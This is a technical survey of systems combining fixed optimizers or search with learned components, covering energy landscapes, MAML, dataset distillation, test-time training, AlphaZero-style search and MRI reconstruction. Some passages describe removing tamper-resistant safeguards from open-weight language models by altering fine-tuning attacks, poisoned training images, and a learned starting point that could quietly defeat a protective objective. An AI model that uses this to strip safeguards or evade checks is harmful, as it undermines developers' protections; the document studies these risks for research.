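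A random step size made much less difference here than it did for the Energy-Based Transformers. The convergence loss made far more difference, but it also complicates what we can infer when a descent settles. In this system, settling is evidence of a correct answer because outer training shaped the landscape that way, not because the optimizer has finished its work. The test puzzles were of the same kind as the training puzzles, so we don't know whether settling would still indicate a correct answer on different ones.

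The last row of the table suggests that following the gradient of an energy works much better than letting a network choose each update directly, though both were tested with settings designed for the energy version. Chen and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't reproduce the Tiny Recursive Model, an existing network with direct updates and several times as many parameters, which solved 87.4% of the same puzzles.

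### Extra steps without any energy

Systems without an energy function can also benefit from longer runs and tolerate a change of solver. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) studied equilibrium models, in which a learned network f takes the input x and the current state z and returns a new state. A solver looks for a state that f leaves unchanged, so that z = f(x, z). Since f can be any network, its updates needn't lower any objective. These models are a useful control because whatever they can do doesn't require a meaningful objective.

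Anil and colleagues proposed that a model makes good use of extra iterations when it is path independent, meaning that it converges to the same result from any starting point. For example, repeating z → (z + 1)/2 leads to 1 from any start, so extra iterations bring the result closer to 1. Repeating z → z + 1 is not path independent, because the result depends on the start and on when the solver stops, and each extra iteration moves it further from the start.

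The Asymptotic Alignment score measures path independence, which is whether a model reaches the same final state regardless of where it starts. The model first runs on each input from its usual starting state, often all zeros. It then runs on the same input again, starting from the final state it reached on a different input. The score is the average similarity between the directions of the two final states, and a score of 1 means that the directions match perfectly.

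They also searched for starting states that would make a model give wrong answers. On mazes larger than those in training, a model with a score of 0.32 was right 87.12% of the time from its usual starting state and never from the states found by the search, while a model with a score of 1.00 was always right from both. The results were similar on a task where the model reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd.

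Across many models, a high score went with high accuracy on problems harder than those in training, given enough iterations. Models with low scores got worse even on familiar problems when they ran for longer than in training. Differences in the models' design could have explained this correlation, so Anil and colleagues tried to change path independence directly. They retrained networks from 12 training set-ups for the zeros-and-ones task. Starting half of the training examples from random states, or running the solver for a random number of iterations, increased both path independence and accuracy. Adding a penalty whenever different starts led to similar final states reduced both.

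The earlier algebra showed that random starts can force the learned parts to do all the computation when the objective is a single bowl and the optimizer takes one step. However, Anil and colleagues trained five-layer networks from random starts that performed poorly with the number of iterations used in training and perfectly with many more. The later iterations must therefore have done a good part of the computation.

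These networks even worked with a different solver. On mazes, one model's accuracy was 99.98% when the solver applied f repeatedly and 99.97% with Broyden's method, a general technique for solving equations. The two solvers ended up in different repeating cycles instead of settling on a single state, but the decoded answers were still right.

A system with no stated objective can keep its answer when given extra iterations, hostile starting points or a new solver. When an energy-based system passes the same tests, this shows that its procedure is reliable over the range tested, but not that the procedure works because the energy measures what its designers intended. The experiments do count against the simplest form of the decoder view, in which the optimizer only reads out an answer that was ready at the start, because a maze solver trained on 9-by-9 mazes needs more iterations to solve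 a 25-by-25 maze.

### A landscape that never saw the optimizer

Training without unrolling removes one explanation for this kind of robustness. If the landscape has never passed a gradient through the optimizer, it can't owe its success to having fitted a particular range of schedules. Wang and Du (2025), in *Equilibrium Matching*, trained an image generator in this way. They take a real image x and random noise ε, mix them in a random proportion, and train a network to output a chosen direction at the mixture:

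mixture: m = γx + (1 − γ)ε

target: (ε − x)c(γ)

The target points from the image towards the noise, so moving against it leads towards the image. The function c shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, which makes real images resting points. Gradient descent runs only after training, starting from pure noise.

In the simplest version, c(γ) is 1 − γ and the target is m − x. A mixture doesn't reveal which image went into it, so the network's best output is m minus the average of all the images that could have produced it. This closely resembles the wrapped predictor, whose gradient is y − f(x), except that the prediction here depends on the current guess. From pure noise, many images are possible and their average is a blur. Each step makes the guess more specific, which changes the next prediction. The learned part supplies a good direction at every point, but it doesn't contain the final image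 before the descent begins.

Wang and Du then changed the optimizer in several ways. They compared their generator with flow matching, a related method in which the network learns to carry noise to an image over a fixed span of time. With 250 steps, flow matching worked properly only at a step size of 0.004, the span divided by the number of steps. Their generator did better at every step size they tried.

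The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores mean they are more alike. The largest model had an FID of 1.93 with plain gradient descent and 1.90 with Nesterov's method, which computes each gradient at a point further along the current direction of travel. A smaller model did about equally well with the two methods (32.85 and 32.97) and somewhat worse with a version of Adam that rescales the gradients (36.35).

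Changing the stopping rule also had modest effects. In a separate comparison, running 250 steps for every image gave an FID of 36.4. Stopping each descent once its gradient was small enough gave an FID of 36.0 with a strict threshold and 39.6 with a loose one, using an average of 657 and 141 network evaluations respectively. More optimization helped slightly, as we would hope if the landscape is meaningful.

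This system has an inner objective only approximately. Its network outputs a direction, and a field of directions is the gradient of an energy only if the changes in energy it implies add up to zero around every closed loop. Wang and Du checked the trained network and found that it was close to meeting this condition. They also built versions with an explicit energy, but these produced worse images than the original, which has no energy value that anyone could read. In a smaller model, the FID rose from 57.54 to 73.40 with one formula for the energy and to 75.53 with another, or to 63.93 when they started from the trained direction network. They recommend the explicit versions mainly as a diagnostic tool.

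The energy values that do exist are not very informative either. Wang and Du trained an explicit-energy model on photographs of animals and vehicles, then checked whether unfamiliar kinds of images had higher energies. They report the probability that a random unfamiliar image has higher energy than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 0.5. This probability was 1.00 for images of a single constant color, but only 0.55 for photographs of house numbers and 0.49 for textures. The average of 0.68 was the best among the models they compared, but using this energy to detect unfamiliar photographs would be little better than guessing.

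Adding two landscapes together is another way to test whether they match their labels. For example, the sum of a landscape for pandas and one for valleys should have its low points at pictures of pandas in valleys. Wang and Du show some convincing pictures like this. Across 100 random pairs of classes, however, an independent image classifier put both classes among its five best guesses for only 1.8% of the combined images, compared with 0.2% for images made from one class alone. Dai and Du note that such combinations depend on how accurate each landscape is, how their scales compare, and whether the optimizer can minimize the sum. Any of these could explain the low rate, as could a classifier that tends to identify one main object in each picture.

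## Experiments on learned starting points

The last set of experiments tested systems in which training supplied much of the inner objective. In model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), the method behind Finn and Levine's theorem, training has less influence on that objective, because programmers write the optimizer and the loss formula, and outer training chooses only the starting weights.

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, designed the method for tasks with very few examples, such as telling five kinds of animal apart from one labelled picture of each. The network starts from weights θ and takes a gradient step on its loss L over those pictures:

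θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

Outer training then measures the loss of the adapted weights θ′ on new pictures from the same task and passes the gradient back through the step to θ. After many tasks, one or a few ordinary gradient steps from θ work well.

Suppose the network has a single weight w, and the loss for each task is ½(w − t)², where t is 2 for half the tasks and 6 for the other half. One gradient step of size 0.5 moves w halfway to t. The best start is 4, which one step moves to 3 when t is 2 and to 5 when t is 6. No single start can store both answers, so the decoder view can't be true of MAML in its simplest form.

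A network with many weights can start with features, such as detectors for fur or wheels, that help with almost any task. If these features are good enough, the gradient steps need to change the network very little. Finn and her co-authors recognized this possibility. They described a good starting point both as a set of broadly useful features that small changes to the last layer can exploit and as a point where small changes in the weights greatly improve the loss on a new task.

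### Removing the inner steps

Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, investigated which description was right. A network's last layer matches features to classes, and it has to change between tasks because the same output may stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next. The researchers asked whether the layers below it, which compute the features, also need to change. They used Omniglot (handwritten characters), with 20 classes per task, and MiniImageNet (photographs), with five.

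"Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?" tests two reduced versions of MAML. ANIL ("almost no inner loop") adapts only the last layer to each task, both during training and afterwards. NIL ("no inner loop") takes a network trained with ANIL and removes its last layer. It then labels a new picture by comparing the picture's features with those of the labelled examples, with no gradient steps.

| Layers that change for a new task | Omniglot, 1 example per class | Omniglot, 5 examples | MiniImageNet, 1 example | MiniImageNet, 5 examples |
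|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (MAML) | 93.7% | 96.4% | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Last layer only (ANIL) | 96.2% | 98.0% | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| None (NIL) | 96.7% | 98.0% | 48.0% | 62.2% |

Raghu and her co-authors took networks trained with full MAML and froze every layer below the last at test time, which removed the gradient steps for those layers. Accuracy on MiniImageNet fell only slightly, from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five.

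On these benchmarks, most of the useful learning is already in the starting point. But NIL still needs the labelled examples, because the features alone don't determine which pictures belong together in a new task. The experiment shows that gradient descent isn't needed to use those examples, since a fixed comparison rule does equally well. With an untrained network, the same rule reached 32.9% and 43.2% accuracy on MiniImageNet, so learned features account for 15 to 19 percentage points.

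The inner optimizer may still shape what the network learns during training, even if designers can delete it later. When Raghu and colleagues replaced its gradient steps with the comparison rule from the start of training, accuracy was only 38.3% with one example and 43.0% with five.

ANIL's learned start is also partly a learned objective, because the frozen features determine how the inner loss depends on the last layer's weights. With the usual classification loss, that objective is convex in those weights, so extra optimization reduces the influence of the last layer's starting weights but not that of the features.

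### Tasks that leave work for the optimizer

Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021) later found, in *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, that these results depend heavily on the benchmark. They built regression tasks in which the functions to learn differed mainly in their early layers, so one set of features was unlikely to work for all of them. They measured how much adaptation changed a network's features on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. The score was about 0.1 for Raghu and her co-authors' networks, compared with 0.36 in one new experiment with 200 training tasks and 0.44 in another with an unlimited supply of sine curves. More than sixteen of the new benchmarks gave scores above 0.12. This is good evidence that the optimizer changed the features, though a large change may not be useful.

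This fits the toy model from Hubinger and his co-authors, in which varied tasks favor work at answer time. *Exploring the Similarity of Representations in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2021) also attributes the small changes in features more to the task than to MAML, because image networks show the same effect in ordinary supervised training.

*The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* (2021) compares MAML with ordinary transfer learning, in which a network learns a standard classification task and then reuses the features it learned. On benchmarks with little variety among tasks, the two methods had statistically equivalent accuracy. This weakens the case that inner steps are needed during training, although the two methods produced quite different features.

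Designers can also force the optimizer to do more. *BOIL* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) reversed ANIL by freezing the last layer and updating only the layers below it. To assign a picture to a class, the gradient step then has to move the picture's features towards a fixed target. On MiniImageNet with five examples per class, BOIL reached 66.5% accuracy, against 61.8% for MAML and 63.0% for ANIL. It also did better on unfamiliar material. After training on photographs of cars, it classified MiniImageNet pictures from one example per class with 33.7% accuracy, against 27.0% for MAML and 20% for guessing. Oh and colleagues concede that their settings suited BOIL better than its rivals, but report that BOIL still did best when each method had settings that suited it.

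How much of the answer is already in MAML's learned starting point depends on the tasks and on which layers can change. The same fixed optimizer does little when tasks are similar and all layers can change, but a good deal when tasks differ or the last layer can't change. *From Trajectories to Instructions* (2026), a paper on agents that learn by trial and error, removes MAML's inner loop and instead adapts the network using a description of the task in words.

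### Running the optimizer for longer

Finn and Levine tested whether outer training fits the start to a particular number of steps. If it does, extra steps should spoil the result, as they did in the one-number example. On Omniglot tasks with 20 characters and one example of each, they trained the start with five inner steps and then ran up to 100. Accuracy on new pictures didn't fall. On a second problem, inferring a sine curve from five points, further steps improved the predictions, especially for curves outside the training range.

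This favors the constraint view, because the inner loss remained useful far beyond the schedule used in training. But the starting point also determined which solution the optimizer found. A network with random starting weights reached about the same accuracy on the 20 labelled characters but did very badly on new ones. Both networks had fitted the examples, so the inner loss could hardly distinguish them. As with the convex objective that has a line of minimizers, the inner loss narrowed the possible outcomes, and the starting point determined which one the optimizer reached.

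Extra steps can also be harmless because they do very little. Miranda and colleagues trained a network with one inner step and ran it for up to 32, and neither its features nor its error changed much. *MAML is a Noisy Contrastive Learner in Classification* (2021) gives a mundane reason why additional steps sometimes help. They offset interference from the last layer's starting weights, which are left over from earlier tasks. When the experimenters set the last layer to zero before each task, networks trained with one inner step learned as fast as those trained with more.

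Finn and Levine's comparison with other learners is stronger evidence that the form of the optimizer matters. They compared MAML with two recurrent meta-learners, which are networks that learn their own way of using the examples. All the methods performed similarly on tasks like those in training. MAML did better on sine curves with larger amplitudes or different phases, and on stretched or slanted characters. On an unfamiliar task, a recurrent learner can rely only on its training, whereas MAML still runs gradient descent on the new examples. MAML's behavior stayed closer to ordinary learning in these experiments, even though Finn and Levine's theorem states that it can express any learning procedure.

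### Training data made for one start

Dataset distillation leaves the network's starting point as it is and instead uses outer training to produce a few synthetic images for the network to learn from. In *Dataset Distillation* (2018), Wang, Torralba and colleagues passed gradients back through the network's training steps to the images' pixels, and also learned the step sizes. The loss formula is standard, but the learned images determine the loss landscape.

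Their main experiments used 100 synthetic images, ten per class. The network took ten gradient steps on them and repeated the sequence three times.

| Training images | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR10 (small photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic images for one known start | 96.6% | 54.0% |
| 100 synthetic images for random starts | 79.5% | 36.8% |
| 100 real images chosen at random | 68.6% | 21.3% |
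| Full training set | about 99% | about 80% |

Accuracy was about 17 percentage points higher on both datasets when the start was known. The first two rows use different images, so this gap doesn't measure how well one set of images works from a new start. Wang and colleagues say that images made for one start transfer poorly to others. Those images often look like noise because they encode information about the network's starting weights as well as about digits or photographs, whereas images made for random starts show recognizable objects.

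A linear model shows why random starts are harder. After one step of size η on M synthetic examples, its weights are

(I − (η/M)dᵀd)θ(0) + (η/M)dᵀt

where the rows of d are the synthetic inputs and t holds their targets. For the result to be right whatever θ(0) is, the first bracket has to be zero. That requires at least as many synthetic examples as the model has inputs, so a model with 784 inputs needs at least 784 examples. The start then cancels out and the synthetic data alone fix the answer, just as the wrapped predictor's answer came entirely from f. With fewer examples, the data can only correct a start that they already anticipate.

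Synthetic images work more easily across different starting points when those starting points are similar. In three experiments, networks that had already learned to read one set of digits were trained on synthetic images to read another. Knowing the exact starting point made very little difference in two of them, with accuracy of 93.2% when it was known and 92.7% when it was not in one, and 97.9% and 95.4% in the other. In the third, where the networks had first learned from photographs of house numbers, accuracy was 96.2% when the starting point was known and 85.2% when it was not.

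A successor, *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* (2019), learns the labels as well as the images. This raised accuracy on CIFAR10 by about 6 points, to 60.0%, when training could fit the labels to one known start, but by only about 3 points with random starts.

Wang and his co-authors also made training images that damage a network. After one gradient step on them, well-trained classifiers mistook most members of one category for another but still classified the other categories accurately. The attack worked on 200 networks that had not been used to make the images. It used an ordinary optimizer and loss formula, so neither offers much protection when an attacker chooses the data.

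### Starts that resist fine-tuning

MAML searches for a starting point from which gradient descent learns quickly. The same method can search for one from which gradient descent learns slowly, which is useful to developers who publish a model's weights. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model on harmful data, and a resistant starting point might prevent this even though the developers don't control the fine-tuning code.

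One example is a network whose output is the product uv, with a harmful task that requires an output of 1. The loss is ½(uv − 1)², and its gradient with respect to u is (uv − 1)v, so a small v makes u change slowly, and vice versa. From u = v = 0.5, ten steps of size 0.1 bring the output to 0.72. From u = v = 0.001, the same ten steps leave it below 0.00001, so an attacker who stops there fails. But from that same start, 100 steps of size 0.1 bring the output above 0.99, and ten steps of size 1 bring it to 0.74.

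Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to a small language model in *Self-Destructing Models*. Their inner loop simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model for an unwanted task. Outer training then changes the starting weights so that the attack works poorly but the model can still perform a permitted task. In the experiment, the model could still learn to identify professions from short biographies, but fine-tuning largely failed to make it identify gender. The paper's stated aim was to make misuse more expensive.

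Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to much larger models in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They simulated many fine-tuning attacks during training and reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. But later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that modest changes to the attack, even to the random order of the training data, could sometimes remove protection that had looked durable in the original tests.

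As the small example would suggest, outer training makes a starting point resistant to the optimizers it simulates, but a real attacker can choose another step size, another dataset or a longer run. An attacker can also discard the weights and train a new model, so a resistant starting point can at most make misuse as hard as training from scratch. That could still be useful against an attacker with little data or computing power.

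Resistance would be more dependable in a system whose optimizer always takes the same few steps on the same loss, because nobody could prolong the run. This is a problem for the constraint view, because if training can produce a starting point that resists a harmful objective, it could in principle also produce one that resists a protective objective. The fixed optimizer would then run exactly as written but make almost no progress. Engineers could detect this by checking whether the objective had fallen, but not by reading the optimizer's code.

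### Language models that train while they read

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use learned starting weights in a language model. The model reads a long text in batches of about 1,000 tokens. After each batch, it takes a gradient step on its next-token loss, which measures how poorly it predicted the tokens it just read, and keeps the updated weights for the next batch. Its attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens, so the weights have to retain anything useful from further back. Outer training chooses the starting weights by passing gradients through these updates.

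The next-token loss can be subverted by training in fewer ways than the layers that Liu and colleagues studied, where training could negate the learned values to cancel a reversed gradient step. Here the target is the next token of the actual text, which training can't alter. A small enough descent step from any learned starting point will therefore improve the prediction of what the model has just read, but whether it also improves the prediction of what comes next depends on the starting point.

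Tandon and colleagues demonstrated this dependence with a small model that had no attention, so only the weight updates could carry information from earlier tokens. When they trained the starting point in the ordinary way, without accounting for the updates, the updates barely helped. When they trained it through the updates, the model predicted almost as well as one with full attention. The optimizer and the loss were the same in both cases, so the learned starting point was necessary. The gradient steps were also necessary, because the starting point couldn't have contained the earlier tokens.

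The benefit was smaller in larger models. With 760 million parameters and texts of 8,000 tokens, the loss was 2.825 without test-time updates and 2.805 with them. The experimenters treat a difference of 0.001 as noise. A version that used learned keys and values reached a loss of 2.818.

With 3 billion parameters and texts of 128,000 tokens, the model had a lower loss at every position than a model with full attention. Most of the advantage came from the earlier tokens. No update happens during roughly the first 1,000 tokens, so any advantage there must come from the weights that training produced. Later in the text, the updates also contribute, and these averages don't separate their effect from that of the trained weights.

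The model with test-time training was much worse than a model with full attention at finding a particular fact in a long text. In three tests that hid a number or code among 128,000 tokens, it succeeded 6%, 5% and 3% of the time, compared with 99%, 86% and 64% for full attention. It did no better than a model with the same limited attention and no updates. One number in a very long text hardly affects the average next-token loss, so the optimizer can keep lowering that loss without retaining the number.

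## Game-playing systems that combine fixed search with learned evaluation

The best-known systems that pair a hand-written optimizer with learned parts play board games. DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero to play Go, and then AlphaZero to play chess and shogi as well. Both choose a move by searching possible continuations. Programmers wrote the search, and training doesn't change it. A neural network estimates how good each position is and which moves are worth trying.

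Training these systems doesn't pass gradients through the search, so they offer only an analogy for what unrolled training does to a learned objective. But researchers have run them with no search, a little search and an enormous amount of search, which makes it easier to tell what the search contributes.

### How the search uses the network

For any position, the network outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which predicts the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of positions one at a time. It follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position, runs the network there, and averages the resulting value into the score of every move on the way, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. At each position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest

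Q + c·P·√N/(1 + n)

Q is the average value found after that move, P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the sum of n over all moves from that position, and c is a constant. When the search ends, the system normally plays the move it tried most often.

The policy can keep the search from trying a good move for a long time. Suppose c is 1, untried moves count as having a value of 0, and the policy's favorite keeps a value of 0.5. If the policy gives the only other move a probability of 10%, the search first tries that move after 41 visits to the favorite. If the policy gives it 1%, this takes about 2,700 visits.

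To train AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues (2017) had it play against itself. They recorded the search's move probabilities π at each position, which come from its visit counts, and the final result z. They then adjusted the network's weights θ to lower

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term moves the value v towards the actual result z, the second moves the policy p towards the search's move probabilities π, and the third keeps the weights small. If the policy gives two moves 60% and 40% but the search gives them 20% and 80%, training moves the policy towards the search's percentages. π and z are fixed numbers during training, so no gradient reaches the search. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which is why DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as its own teacher.

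The learned value predicts who will win, so its meaning doesn't depend on the search. The search still affects training indirectly. It selects the moves in the practice games, so the network learns only from positions those games reach.

### Looking ahead inside the network

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a system with a hard-coded search would gain less from learning another one. AlphaZero's training gives some reason to expect the opposite, because the policy is trained to predict the outcome of a search before the search runs, and looking ahead is a good way to do that.

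Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine of the AlphaZero type, and studied the network alone. Leela's developers had trained the network on search results from an earlier model. The network keeps separate internal numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for information about a future move in the activations for the squares it involves.

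They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. Each puzzle has a single winning first move, followed by the opponent's reply and the player's next move, which they call the third move. For each puzzle, they changed the board slightly in a way that affected the best move. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed board into a run on the original board. If this made the network much less likely to choose the correct move, the network was using information stored on that square.

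Copying the activations for the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. Copying those for most other squares had far less effect. One part of the network carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in that part to zero had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. A simple classifier trained on the network's activations identified the third move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for one trained on the activations of a network with random weights.

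So the explicit search didn't stop the network from learning to look ahead. It might have reduced the look-ahead, but we can't tell without a matching network trained without search. Search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense also requires scoring several candidates against an objective, so following one line of play doesn't qualify. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares lines.

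Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the network weighs alternative lines against each other, using 609 puzzles that have two roughly equally good lines. Disrupting information about the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as we would expect if it does. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though those of the seventh were faint and the results varied a lot with the type of position. He couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching as the explanation.

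A newer Leela network handles its candidate moves largely separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) identified the 100 internal features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves, and found an average overlap of 7%. The network could still be comparing candidates through separate pathways, but one of the paper's examples doesn't look much like a reliable search. White could give checkmate immediately, yet the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers removed a white pawn that had no part in the checkmate, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 91.7%. A program that tried each move and checked for checkmate would have found it with or without the pawn.

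Look-ahead can also work without determining the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations at each layer of Jenner and colleagues' network into move probabilities. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favored the right move but the final output didn't. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to replace them with quieter moves. Adjusting the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the solutions.

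Finding a search-like process inside a network therefore doesn't let us predict what the network will do, but it does show that something like planning also happens outside the hand-written search. The code for that search can't fully explain how the system plans.

### How much the search contributes

Leela plays its policy's top move when its search budget is one position. When Sandmann and colleagues switched search back on, it corrected nearly all of the mistakes they had observed with search off.

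| Search budget (positions) | Puzzles with the right first move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 800 | 97.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

This is clear evidence that the search does more than read out the policy's answer. But the search relied on the network's other output, the learned value, which in 97% of the puzzles already rated the position after the correct move above the position after the policy's choice. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that Leela's developers use to produce training targets, which typically stopped after about 860 visits. It favored the wrong move in only 49 puzzles, and in most of these the learned value wrongly rated the position after the correct move as lost.

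Search also makes the system much stronger over whole games. Elo ratings measure playing strength from results, and a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, a gain of more than 2,100 points. Even without search, the network was nearly as strong as the complete system that beat the European Go champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144.

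*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a recent chess program. Its rating rose from 1,658 with the policy alone to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. At this level, a better network improved the rating more than a tenfold increase in search did. A much smaller network, trained to imitate the main one, reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, while the main network reached about 3,114 with 10,000.

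Testing a trained system with its search removed may overstate how much strong play depends on search. Leela's policy learns to match a search's visit counts, which *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out are only a noisy guide to the best move for a program that plays without searching. A network trained specifically to play without search could be stronger at it.

Some networks play very well with almost no search. DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional search-based engine. The transformer reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games on the website Lichess, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), which describes the network, says that it didn't fully close the gap to Stockfish and that the "grandmaster-level" label holds only against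 human opponents. In Millidge's terms, training amortized much but not all of Stockfish's search.

Search after training matters less in some other settings. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick and colleagues (2020) altered and removed parts of the search in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that replaces the rules of the game with a learned model. In most of their environments, search helped mainly during training, by producing better policy targets and more informative experience. Shallow planning often did as well as deeper planning. In unfamiliar situations, extra search helped only slightly, and only if the learned model was very accurate.

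That is close to what the decoder view predicts, though for a different reason. The search helps during training, but the network learns its results, so the search adds little afterward. Hamrick and her co-authors caution that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated planning. Chess and Go do, because they have far too many positions for a network to learn the right move in each.

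### When the learned value is wrong

In practice, a search of a chess or Go position stops long before the end of the game and uses a learned value to evaluate the positions it reaches. A search that followed every line to the end wouldn't need this estimate, because the rules determine who has won a finished game. If the learned value is wrong throughout the part of the tree that the search explores, averaging more of its estimates doesn't help.

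Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The opponent played badly enough to lose to human amateurs, but it led KataGo into positions that KataGo's network seriously misjudged.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
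| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, which took more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost most of the games. The last two win rates are too imprecise to tell apart, but search clearly helped overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that search can make such a program more robust but won't make it fully robust on its own.

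In the games it lost, KataGo typically predicted a win with more than 99% confidence for most of the game. Its confidence often collapsed only one move before it lost a large group of stones. To discover the danger earlier, the search would have to follow the right line almost to that point. With three plausible moves at every turn, looking ten moves ahead means checking 59,049 lines, and looking twenty ahead means about 3.5 billion. The policy reduces the number of lines to check, but it comes from the same network as the mistaken evaluation.

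KataGo's developers then started a small share of its practice games from the kind of position that had caused it trouble. The original opponent won none of 50 games against a retrained network that used 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network when the network used 4,096 visits per move, and 17.5% of 40 games when it used 100,000. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new opponents could still beat KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much of this training as the earlier network had.

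A hand-written rule worked better against a narrower weakness. An earlier opponent won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by exploiting a mistake about when to pass. Wang and colleagues added a rule that allowed KataGo to pass only when passing couldn't change the result, and that opponent then lost all 1,000 games. The rule worked because programmers could state exactly which moves to forbid. It didn't help with the positions that KataGo misjudged later, because nobody had a comparable rule for recognizing them.

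These failures show that a readable, competent search can choose a bad plan and rate it very likely to succeed when its learned evaluation is wrong, even with a search budget far beyond ordinary use. They don't show that training had fitted KataGo's value to its search, because the value had these gaps even though no gradient passed through the search when KataGo learned to predict the results of its practice games.

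### When the model is learned too

MuZero gives training more influence. AlphaZero's search knows exactly which position follows each move, whereas MuZero's search works through a learned model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes the model with three functions:

s(0) = h(observations)

r(k), s(k) = g(s(k−1), a(k))

p(k), v(k) = f(s(k))

The function h turns what the system has observed into an internal state s(0). For each imagined action a(k), g predicts a reward r(k) and the next internal state, and f predicts a policy and a value from that state. Training passes gradients through repeated uses of g, but not through the tree search.

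MuZero's internal states only have to support good predictions of rewards, values and policies, so they need not correspond to a board or a picture of the game. A person could read every line of MuZero's search code and still not know what future the search is evaluating.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He et al., 2023) examines how well MuZero's learned model evaluates policies. The model generalized poorly to policies unlike those in its training, which limited how much planning could improve on the current policy. The learned policy reduced this problem by steering the search towards actions for which the model was more accurate.

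The earlier example shows why more search could then lead to a worse move. Suppose the policy gives a bad move a probability of 1%, but the model wrongly predicts that this move leads to a certain win. A search with 50 visits never tries it and plays the policy's preferred move. A search with 10,000 visits tries it after about 2,700, finds a predicted value of 1, and uses the remaining visits on it. The longer search chooses the worse move because it is better at maximizing the model's predictions.

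Search helped in Leela's puzzles by selecting moves the policy ranked lower, which worked because the learned value was usually right. MuZero's policy is useful partly because it keeps the search away from positions where the learned model is wrong. Robotics designers who plan with learned models can also have searches that run into model errors, and they have no exact rules to use instead.

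## Imaging, control and decision systems with built-in solvers

AlphaZero and MuZero are trained without passing gradients through their search. In medical imaging, energy trading and robot control, however, engineers often train the learned parts through a solver or on the quality of its output. These solvers also rely partly on what people have written down, such as the physics of a scanner or the limits of a motor. We can ask how much the written parts still guarantee after the rest has been trained.

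### Images from incomplete scans

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures how strongly a slice of the body contains various wave-like patterns, and a program works out the image from those measurements. Taking fewer measurements makes the scan faster, but many different images may then fit the data equally well.

Gilton, Ongie and Willett (2021), in *Deep Equilibrium Architectures for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, write the measurements as y = Ax plus noise, where x is the image and A is a known matrix that describes the scanner. The classical method looks for the image that minimizes

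½‖y − Ax‖² + r(x)

The first term penalizes images that don't fit the measurements. The second is a hand-written preference among images, for example for small pixel values. An unrolled network keeps the data-fit term but puts a trained network R in place of the gradient of r:

x(k+1) = x(k) + ηAᵀ(y − Ax(k)) − ηR(x(k))

Designers usually use 5 to 10 of these steps and train R on the quality of the final image. When Gilton and his co-authors wrote their paper, most of the top entries in fastMRI, a public MRI reconstruction competition, were some kind of unrolled network.

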